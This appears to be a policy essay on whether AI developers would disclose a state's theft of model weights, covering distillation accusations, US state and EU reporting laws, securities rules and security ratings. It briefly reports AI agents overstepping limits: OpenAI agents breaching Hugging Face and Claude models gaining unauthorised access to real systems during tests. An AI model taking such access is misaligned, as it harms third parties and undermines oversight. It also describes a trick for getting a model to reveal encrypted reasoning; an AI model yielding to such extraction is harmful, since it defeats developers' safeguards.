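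|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | People working for Moonshot AI | Part of a campaign that involved up to 15,000 suspicious users |

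The Alibaba figures work out to about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day for six weeks, which is no more than a busy programmer might need. The campaign becomes visible only when somebody compares thousands of accounts, so only the developer is likely to notice it.

Anthropic gave more grounds for its February accusations than it had for GTG-1002. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic said it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but it only described the evidence, so outsiders cannot check it.

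Anthropic's accusation also supported a policy it favors, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Critics of these controls point to the rapid progress of Chinese models. Anthropic answered that this progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips. It offered no measurement of how much the Chinese models had gained. The claim needs one for DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, although a small number of well-chosen examples can be valuable in training. The policy argument doesn't make the accusation false, but Anthropic had more to gain from making it than a company only reporting a breach of its terms.

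OpenAI first complained to Congress, in a disclosure about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, cites that disclosure as support for Anthropic's account. Some developers encrypt the reasoning their models produce while working through a problem, and OpenAI's later post on Moonshot described a new way around this encryption. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the users copied the encrypted reasoning into a new conversation and got the model to write it out in plain language.

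OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July and said it had stopped it by 28 July. It announced the campaign two months later. Outside researchers had reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, so the company was no longer the only one that knew of the problem. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on Moonshot's behalf but wasn't sure whether the rest was connected. It published no technical grounds for naming Moonshot and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

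The US government supported the developers more openly than it had supported Google in 2010. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in a memo that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander". On 8 September the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published an advisory with the FBI and CISA that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reported that, according to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies called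 distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

The agencies claimed only a weak link to the Chinese state. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which does not mean it ordered them. The advisory is also not fully independent confirmation, because the agencies probably relied in part on the developers' records of who used their models. But the agencies have their own sources and were willing to put their names to the accusation.

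Chinese critics dispute how American developers describe distillation, as well as the facts. An article published by Fudan University (2026) argued that the developers were presenting a widely accepted industry technique as intellectual property theft and even as a threat to national security. The developers have a stronger case when they point to the fraudulent accounts than when they call distillation theft, since Anthropic accepts distillation in other circumstances.

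### Reporting misuse and reporting a breach

Recently, developers have announced their own breaches at least as quickly as other people's misconduct. OpenAI disclosed the Axios incident after ten days and the recorder incident after 13, while Anthropic took two months to disclose GTG-1002's misconduct and OpenAI took three to disclose Moonshot's. The bigger difference is in whom the developers blame. Both have accused Chinese companies by name, and Anthropic has accused the Chinese state, but OpenAI named no government in any of its 2026 announcements about its own security, even when outside experts suspected North Korea.

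This is roughly what we would expect, given how much each kind of announcement could hurt the developer. A developer that reports misuse can take credit for catching the culprit, while one that reports a breach has to explain why its own defences failed. Accusing Chinese companies also helps developers who want tighter chip controls. But part of the difference may be that developers have more misuse to report, since it happens constantly on a service with millions of users and their own logs record it. Outsiders don't know how many breaches developers have had.

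The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 helps to distinguish disclosures that companies choose to make from those they have to make. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, announced an intrusion and said it suspected an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, but didn't know whose it was. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own agents had caused the breach, as Business Standard reported. Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role only that week, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

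OpenAI's admission was quick and embarrassing, but it had little choice, because the victim had already gone public and was working with OpenAI to contain the damage. Hugging Face had more choice, and it told the public before it knew who had attacked it. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI treated its belief about who the hacker was as a reason to say nothing.

OpenAI's 2023 breach is still the closest known parallel to a theft of weights, because the hacker took the company's own secrets, customers did not have to act and no outsider is known to have noticed. It is only one case, and OpenAI did not think a state was involved. The company has since reported smaller breaches and gone to the FBI about the recorder. But each of its 2026 announcements about its own security came when customers needed instructions, another organisation had already revealed the attack, or a criminal case was under way.

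## Would the law make an AI developer disclose the theft of a model?

The circumstances behind OpenAI's 2026 announcements might all be absent if a state stole model weights. There might be no update for customers to install, no other organisation that had already revealed the attack, and nobody to prosecute. A legal duty could then be the only outside reason for the developer to disclose the theft.

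Suppose hackers working for a foreign government copy the weights of a frontier model and leave the original untouched. They take no personal data and nobody is hurt. The developer's security team discovers the theft in December 2026, and no outsider knows about it.

The American state laws on frontier AI mention stolen weights, but none would apply. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice would probably have to tell European regulators within five days. A developer with listed shares might also have to tell its investors, and only that disclosure would be public.

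### State laws that wait for an injury

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), copying the weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer in the hypothetical case therefore does not have to report the theft to California.

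This limit looks deliberate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill lists an amendment that narrowed some categories, presumably including stolen weights, to incidents that actually cause harm.

The injury condition also weakens the law's emergency rule, which gives a developer 24 hours to warn the authorities about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft that hasn't hurt anyone yet isn't a critical safety incident, so on a literal reading the rule doesn't apply even if the developer expects the thieves to use its model in an attack next week.

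Another category, harm from a "catastrophic risk", wouldn't cover human hackers copying the weights, because the harm has to come from something a model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If the hackers had sent an unsupervised AI agent to steal the weights, a lawyer could argue that the theft counted. The category includes more than $1 billion in damage to property, and the law counts intangible property, which could include weights. But the lawyer would have to explain how the developer had lost property that it still possessed. A fall in the developer's share price wouldn't count, because the committee's analysis lists lost equity value among the law's exemptions.

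The theft could become reportable later. If the foreign state used the model to attack a hospital and a patient died, the developer would have 15 days to report this after discovering it. But the developer might never find out. Anthropic could see what the GTG-1002 hackers typed into Claude because they were using its service, but a state running stolen weights on its own computers would leave the developer no such record.

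New York at first passed a broader law. The original RAISE Act listed "unauthorized access to the model weights" among reportable incidents, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An incident also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. A hostile state's theft of a frontier model would probably have met that condition.

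The governor signed this version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, who introduced them the next month. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article and defines a weight theft in the same words as California's law, including the injury condition. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts with California's 15 days. The shorter deadline applies to a theft only if the theft meets the law's definition.

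Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Its incident reporting duty also begins on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its core requirements as substantially the same as those of California and New York. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes the injury condition, but MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable without mentioning it.

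Illinois creates one other way for a theft to become public. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its published safety framework, which must cover the protection of unreleased weights. The auditor could easily learn of a theft. The developer must publish the auditor's report, but it may remove details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity if it describes the kind of information it removed.

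Even a theft that did cause injury might not become public, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. State officials must produce yearly reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, but must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's security. There are so few frontier developers that if a report listed one stolen model, journalists might still know which companies to ask.

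### Europe's five-day deadline

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. Recital 115, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists model theft among the dangers that these companies should guard against. The European Commission published the details in a Code of Practice in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it.

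The Code gives signatories five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". Its glossary, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines such exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor". A breach need not cause injury to be reportable. The duty covers a model's entire lifecycle, which suggests that it includes the theft of an unreleased model.

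A developer that didn't want to disclose a theft could make two arguments. First, the five-day deadline applies if the "involvement" of the company's model led to the breach, and the developer could say that the model was stolen in the breach but didn't cause it. Second, the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, which a theft might not have. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the Code for leaving the criteria for reporting serious incidents open.

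A company that has signed the Code would struggle to make either argument. The Code gives the exfiltration of weights as an example, and its glossary would have no reason to mention unauthorised actors if theft by outsiders didn't count. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists weight exfiltration under the five-day limit. A company that hasn't signed is in a stronger position. It may show that it complies with the Act by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, and it could argue that a theft without consequences is not a serious incident.

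Within five days the developer has to submit a report giving the dates, the chain of events, the model involved, its own response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It must also record anything it doesn't know. It has to update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final one, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under such a rule, Microsoft would have had to record in 2023 that it didn't know how Storm-0558 obtained its signing key.

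All of this goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and sometimes to national authorities. The Code asks companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, without sensitive details, but does not ask them to publish their incident reports. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

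### Critical infrastructure, defence and personal data

The American law that best fits the theft of a model, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), was not yet in operation in December 2026. Congress passed it in 2022, but companies have no duty to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its September 2026 target for the final version and sent that version to the White House budget office on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the review was still under way on 10 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the rule to take effect.

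Under the proposal, a company in one of 16 critical sectors would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA. A substantial loss of confidentiality counts even without injury or disruption, so the theft of a company's most valuable secret should qualify. Information technology is one of the sectors, so a large AI developer would probably have to report the theft of a model.

This isn't certain, because CISA drew its definitions from plans for each sector, many of which date from 2015 and were never meant to settle who a regulation applies to. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* says it is unclear how CISA will change which companies are covered, after industry and Congress complained that its proposal was too broad. It also says that defence contractors with security clearances already have to report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. A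 developer that does classified work could therefore have to report a theft to the military, though whether that duty extends to weights stored on a separate commercial system would depend on the contract and the regulations.

Data breach laws wouldn't make a developer disclose the theft of a model, because they apply to compromised personal data. A model can memorise fragments of its training data, including personal details, so a regulator might argue that the stolen weights contained some, but few developers would raise that argument themselves. Hackers who reached the weights would quite likely have read employees' messages on the way. The developer might then have to notify those employees, but the notice could mention only the messages, much as Microsoft's duty to report exposed personal information didn't require it to mention Russia.

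### When investors have to know

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so Item 1.05 now applies to it whenever it decides that a cyber incident is material. The same rule applies to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is also listed. OpenAI's duty depends on whether its shares are listed.

Anthropic would find it hard to call the theft of its best model immaterial. Its value depends largely on having models that others can't match, and competitiveness is one of the factors the SEC told companies to weigh. Its lawyers could argue that no customer had left, that a foreign intelligence service was unlikely to sell the model, and that a newer model would replace it within months. Alphabet could make the same case more convincingly because it earns most of its money from advertising. The same theft could be material at one developer and immaterial at another, and each company makes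 that judgement itself.

A filing could also be delayed or vague. The Attorney General can postpone it for reasons of national security, as happened with F5, and a foreign state obtaining a frontier model would be an obvious case for using that power. The filing would have to describe the nature of the incident, but it would not have to name the country responsible.

A company that decided the theft was immaterial could still mislead investors if it kept telling them that a theft might happen, as Yahoo did after its data breach. The general rules against misleading investors also apply to private share sales, so an unlisted developer that hid a theft while raising money would risk breaking them. It could avoid that risk by telling the investors in confidence.

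### The duties compared

| Law | Does it apply to this theft? | Deadline | Who receives the report | Would the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, since nobody was hurt | 15 days if someone were hurt | Office of Emergency Services | Only through anonymised totals |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No, for the same reason | 72 hours if someone were hurt | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only through anonymised totals |
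| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | No, for the same reason | 72 hours if someone were hurt | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Only through anonymised totals, or possibly an audit |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, for companies that signed the Code | 5 days | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | No |
| CIRCIA | Not in December 2026; probably once the rule takes effect | 72 hours | CISA | Not from the report itself |
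| Data breach laws | No, since no personal data was taken | None | Nobody | No |
| Item 1.05, listed developer | Yes, if the company decides the theft is material | 4 business days after that decision | Investors, through a public filing | Yes |
| Item 1.05, unlisted developer | No | None | Nobody | No |

In December 2026, a privately owned American developer that had not signed the EU Code could probably have kept this theft to itself, unless a contract required disclosure. A developer that had signed would have had to tell the EU, but none of these laws would have required it to tell the US government.

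The gaps exist because the laws have different purposes. The state AI laws are meant to prevent disasters and treat stolen weights as a possible cause of harm, so the duty to report begins only when harm occurs. Cybersecurity rules treat the loss of a secret as an incident in itself, but they are meant to inform agencies. Item 1.05 requires a public statement because it is meant to protect people who buy shares. Whether the public hears about a stolen model therefore depends more on who owns the developer than on how dangerous the model is.

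### Confidential reports or publication?

The best argument for confidential reporting is that if the thieves don't know anyone has noticed the theft, officials can more effectively trace the stolen copy, look for the same hackers at other developers, and prepare for attacks that use the model. Microsoft had a similar reason to delay its first post about Storm-0558. A developer may also be more willing to tell an agency what it suspects, including embarrassing guesses, if it knows the report won't become public.

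The public could do little with an immediate warning. People whose email is exposed can change their passwords, but they have no similar way to protect themselves from a copied model in a foreign data centre. So confidential reporting is the better choice for the first days or weeks.

But these arguments only apply if there is a report. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* supported California's reporting system, arguing that governments need to step in before incidents "escalate into catastrophic outcomes". The final law, though, doesn't require developers to report stolen weights until someone is injured.

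The case for publicly disclosing a theft gets stronger with time. Developers publish frameworks describing how they protect their weights, and outsiders can't judge those promises if failures are kept secret. Publication also lets others check the developer's account, as Wiz did with Microsoft's stolen key. An agency that receives a confidential report may have its own reasons to keep it secret. Google told the FBI about the theft of its surveillance records, and the public learned of it three years later from a newspaper.

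There could be good reason to keep some details secret permanently, such as how investigators identified the thieves. The theft itself is different, because the thieves already know about it. A law could set a fixed date for disclosing the theft and let officials postpone it for stated reasons, which would keep most of the benefits of confidential reporting. Item 1.05 already works roughly like this for listed companies, but none of the AI laws has such a provision.

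### What a developer could still say

These laws don't stop a developer from publicly announcing a theft after reporting it, or without reporting it if no report is required. It could name the country responsible, explain how the hackers got in, or say only that a model had been stolen. A government might ask it to wait, and it could not disclose classified information.

The three state laws bar a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knew its weights had been stolen and still assured the public that they were secure could break this rule. The rule doesn't prohibit silence, so a cautious lawyer might see it as a reason to publish less.

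A developer could use the same laws to commit itself to disclosure. California and New York require large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and Illinois will too from 2028. If a framework promised to announce any theft of weights within, say, 90 days, breaking that promise would be illegal, and New York's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The developer could withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Withdrawing it soon after a theft would give outsiders a strong reason to ask why.

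## Do AI developers face the pressures that moved Google and Microsoft?

An AI developer may have reasons to announce a theft even if no law requires it. Google and Microsoft had several, many of which came from outsiders who already knew about the intrusion or whose data the hackers had reached. A theft of model weights may involve no such outsiders.

### Victims and witnesses

The emails stolen from Google and Microsoft belonged to their customers. Google had to contact Tenzin Seldon before it could examine her account, and Microsoft had to tell government departments that hackers were reading their mail. Any of them could have gone to a reporter. A model's weights belong only to the developer, and its customers lose nothing when a foreign state copies them. People might suffer later if the state used the model in cyberattacks, but they could not easily trace the harm to the theft.

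The Storm-0558 hackers also had to return to Microsoft's servers whenever they wanted to read mail, and the State Department caught them because those visits left records. Someone who stole a model's weights could use the model without returning to the developer's servers, so that use would leave no such records there.

Outsiders could still learn of the theft. The thief might sell or publish the model, though a spy agency would have little reason to. A foreign company might release a model that behaved suspiciously like the original, but that would no longer be strong evidence of theft, because distillation could also explain the resemblance. American intelligence agencies might find the copy while spying on the country that took it. This is probably the most likely way the theft would be discovered, but the public would be least likely to hear about it, because the agencies would want to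 protect their source.

A theft of know-how might leave even less trace. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A developer could therefore lose much of its advantage without any large file leaving its network. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 took information closer to know-how than to weights.

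| Pressure | Google, 2010 | Microsoft, 2023 and 2024 | Developer whose weights a state has copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders whose data the hackers reached | Activists with Gmail accounts | Government departments, companies and individuals | Possibly none |
| Outsiders who could detect the intrusion | Other targets of the campaign | The State Department, in 2023 | Perhaps intelligence agencies |
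| Customers who had to act | Some activists | Customers who had emailed secrets to Microsoft | None |
| Legal deadline for a public statement | None known | Item 1.05, in 2024 | Item 1.05, if the developer has listed shares and finds the theft material |
| Policy dispute that an announcement could serve | Censorship in China | None obvious | US controls on chip exports |

### A one in ten chance of exposure

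The earlier decision model used invented figures of 100 for the cost of announcing (C), 20 for the benefit (B) and 300 for the cost of exposure (E). With these, a company does better to announce if it thinks the chance of exposure, p, is above about 27%.

Suppose the lack of victims and witnesses lowers p to 10%. Hiding the theft then costs an expected 0.1 × 300 = 30, while announcing it still costs 80, so the developer keeps quiet. With p at 10%, announcing would be the better choice only if the cost of exposure rose from 300 to more than 800, or the benefit of announcing rose from 20 to more than 70.

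The 10% is a guess, and a disciplined intelligence service might keep the figure lower. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows about the theft, but Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that a developer might not. In July the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not noticed the incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to review past tests.

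Anthropic probably watches its weights more closely than its test runs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, published on rud.is, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network, requires two people to approve access to weights, and monitors its systems centrally for unusual activity. In 2024 it also described plans to plant fake weights that would set off an alarm if an intruder touched them. These measures should reveal a crude theft, but a state would try hard to be more subtle.

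### Level 3 of 5

RAND published a scale in 2024 for rating how well a developer protects its weights. Each level has a set of security measures meant to stop a particular kind of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
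| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In one RAND example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, and the most capable state more than 80%. RAND's Level 5 is so demanding that it includes some measures that weren't yet feasible.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify the report and that neither company had immediately answered its questions. Neither that story nor ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which also summarizes the article, identifies the assessors or dates their work, so outsiders can't tell whether the ratings were current or which requirements the companies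 had missed.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The summary above Mehta's article wrongly calls level 3 "required"; RAND offered the levels as guidelines. newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek account of the story, notes that the assessments concern how well the companies could resist an attack, not whether anyone has stolen a model.

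The rating is plausible, because Anthropic has said something similar about itself. According to rud.is's summary of its August risk report, Anthropic's protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers with previously unknown attack methods. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most developers were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3, and that a few might be starting level 4.

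OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times article, reports that the company had moved much of its technology to computers disconnected from the internet, installed fingerprint scanners and, to protect its weights, blocked outside connections unless staff specifically approved them. Rosen recommends isolating systems in this way. Either OpenAI had only partly isolated its systems, or level 3 requires much more than this.

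A rating near level 3 means a state could plausibly steal a model from either company. The rating also affects how embarrassing it would be to announce a theft. Anthropic could say it had warned that it couldn't stop such an attack, while OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection.

### What Anthropic has promised

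Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does not commit the company to telling the public if someone steals its model weights. In the version that took effect on 8 July, the main text requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its security measures and discusses how effective they are. Anthropic could hardly do that honestly for a model that a foreign state had copied without mentioning the theft, so the policy comes close to an indirect promise to disclose within about six months.

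But Anthropic may redact its reports for reasons including national security restrictions, trade secrets and public safety. It promises to mark every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason, which may be vague. According to rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten security controls listed in its August report, without identifying which six. It could redact a sentence about a theft in the same way, though readers would see that something was missing.

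Under another clause, if a staff member reports a breach of the policy, and Anthropic finds that the report is true and involves a material safety risk, the company will promptly tell its board and "may provide public notice". A theft by a state wouldn't necessarily be a breach, because Anthropic doesn't claim to be able to stop state hackers. In May 2025 it also narrowed its security standard to exclude all insiders working under a state's influence, not just "highly sophisticated" ones.

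Anthropic has supported confidential reporting to governments more clearly than publication. When it endorsed California's SB 53, Anthropic praised the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It did not ask for a public report. (As the previous section explained, that duty covers stolen weights only after someone dies or is injured.)

Anthropic's record is more encouraging than its promises. In the August report, it admitted that for eleven months it had run no blocking filters for biological weapons on traffic from its data-labelling contractors, which involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. It also described how some contractors had used a flaw in a data collection platform to reach models including Mythos Preview, which was available to them for about two weeks. No customer appears to have demanded either admission. The blogger thezvi was impressed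 that Anthropic had revealed so much it "did not have to disclose", provided it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

But Anthropic had already corrected these failures and said it had found no sign of serious harm. It had closed the contractors' route into its models the day it learned of it. A company that reports a mistake it has repaired can take credit for the repair. Nobody can retrieve stolen weights, so a company announcing their theft would have to admit permanent damage. Anthropic's accounts of repaired failures are therefore only a rough guide to how it would handle a theft. The policy could also change before it was tested. It has gone through nine versions since 2023, and thezvi no longer takes such documents literally, because he expects developers to adjust a rule that catches something they consider harmless.

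### People who might talk

Employees are the most likely source of a leak. They revealed OpenAI's 2023 breach and the theft of Microsoft's bug database, and AI developers employ many people who joined because they worry about what the technology could do. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly, according to WDBO. Anthropic's policy is not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Staff must still protect trade secrets, but they would probably feel freer to speak.

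The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about the theft. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. If one of those reports described a theft, and each of 200 employees independently had a one in 500 chance of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 33%, which is above the 27% threshold. If only 20 people knew, it would be about 4%.

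A developer can therefore reduce p by telling fewer people, which good security already requires. According to Babel, staff working on one secret OpenAI model had to check that colleagues were cleared for the project before discussing it in a shared office. The same habit would help contain news of a theft. Employees might also willingly keep quiet if the FBI told them that publicity would warn the thieves.

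### Investors and chip controls

Yahoo's breach became harder to hide when Verizon's lawyers asked about past breaches. A share listing creates similar pressure, because banks, auditors and lawyers examine the company. Anthropic went through this before it listed its shares in November 2026. A developer that hid a theft while selling shares would face lawsuits if the theft became known, so a listing raises E as well as p.

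It also raises C, since a public company's shareholders can sue after an honest announcement too. The net effect probably still favours disclosure. A listed developer that considers staying silent, unlike an unlisted one, has to decide whether the theft is material, and somebody has to put their name to that decision.

A developer's interest in chip controls could raise B. Anthropic already cites distillation by Chinese companies as a reason to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and a proven theft of a model by the Chinese state would be stronger evidence of hostile intent. The theft would also strengthen the case for restrictions because a thief needs advanced chips to run a stolen model for many users. Few of the companies in the earlier cases stood to gain a policy they wanted from their own breach.

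This benefit depends on who the thief is. Disclosing a theft by Russia or a friendly government would do little to strengthen the case against selling chips to China. Disclosing any theft might also persuade Congress to regulate the developer instead of the chips. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more" about security. A company that announced a theft would strengthen her argument.

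### Reasons to keep quiet

An embarrassing disclosure recently drew Anthropic criticism from lawmakers. Eleven days after the company reported the three incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems, a group led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to its chief executive. The letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), acknowledged that Anthropic had disclosed some information but complained that it hadn't released the relevant logs, and raised the possibility of negligence. In a second letter, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether it had told any government body, affected party or the public about certain events.

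The lawmakers' questions were reasonable, but a company that had said nothing would have received neither letter, and executives at other developers could easily draw that lesson. Still, the first letter evidently didn't deter Anthropic, which continued to publish its failures, including the gap in its biological weapons filters.

Competition could encourage or discourage disclosure. Customers can switch models fairly easily, and a rival's sales staff would bring up a theft. Business customers might not care, though, if the hackers hadn't touched their own data. If the same hackers had attacked several developers, each might wait for another to disclose first. There are few frontier developers, so after one announcement reporters would ask all the others whether they had lost a model too. Refusing to comment would then look much worse than it did when dozens of companies declined to comment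 on Aurora.

The US government's wishes may matter more than any of this, because officials could have strong reasons to keep a theft secret. They might want to trace the stolen copy, feed the thieves false information, or avoid revealing how they knew. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments with developers, which would help them defend their models, but a developer might then learn of a theft from information it couldn't legally publish. In past cases, the FBI kept quiet about Google's surveillance records, but the Justice Department only delayed F5's disclosure.

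A dispute over encryption in early December 2026 hints at how the government might treat an AI developer's secret. On 2 December the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, and officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. OpenAI and Anthropic then published a joint statement on advances in cryptography. The public learned that a danger existed but not exactly what the companies had found. Officials could handle a stolen model similarly, by warning generally about foreign interest in model weights without naming a victim.

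### Listed companies and the rest

Google and Microsoft would face more pressure to disclose an intrusion than a privately owned developer would. They file reports with the SEC, they run teams that track state hackers, and journalists would compare their conduct with how they handled earlier intrusions. In January 2024 Microsoft volunteered that it had no evidence of hackers reaching its AI systems, so it already treated that as something outsiders would want to know. After making such a statement once, a company may find it harder to explain saying nothing the next time.

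Google's past practice is a weaker guide to what it would do today than it looks. Brin and Page decided to confront China in 2010, and neither is now Google's chief executive. The company also did not disclose the theft of surveillance records at the time.

Anthropic became a listed company so recently that nobody knows how it will interpret Item 1.05. The best evidence of how an unlisted developer behaves is still OpenAI's silence in 2023.

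Some developers also store weights with cloud providers. Rud.is reports that Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. If hackers copied a model from a provider's data centre, both companies would know, and each would have to trust the other to stay silent. The provider might discover the theft first, which would put the developer in a position closer to Microsoft's in 2023.

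### Would they disclose?

The best reason to expect disclosure is that a serious theft would be very hard to keep within a small group. The developer would need its engineers to investigate, its board to approve the response and the FBI to look for the thieves. If it had signed the EU's code of practice, it would probably have to tell European regulators within five days. Its leaders would remember that OpenAI's much smaller secret lasted only fifteen months. They could expect some sympathy if they blamed China, and they might want the public to take the danger more seriously. If the company had listed shares, a long silence would be reckless because it could lead to an SEC investigation.

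This argument works only if the developer tells enough people about the theft, and the developer decides how many to tell. The strongest case for expecting silence starts with a theft that the developer discovers months late, from an ambiguous log entry. A few security staff and lawyers investigate. They cannot prove that a complete copy left the network, and the FBI asks them to say nothing while it investigates. By the time the investigation ends, the company has released a better model, so the stolen one seems less important. Nobody decides to conceal the theft permanently, but announcing it never seems necessary.

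An unlisted developer, even one whose leaders sincerely believe in openness, seems more likely to tell the government and leave the public to learn of the theft from a reporter. Public disclosure is more likely from Anthropic or Google, because the SEC's rule would force someone to make a decision. The chance is perhaps slightly better than even if investigators were sure that a state had taken a leading model. The announcement would probably still come weeks or months after the discovery and leave out how the thieves got in.
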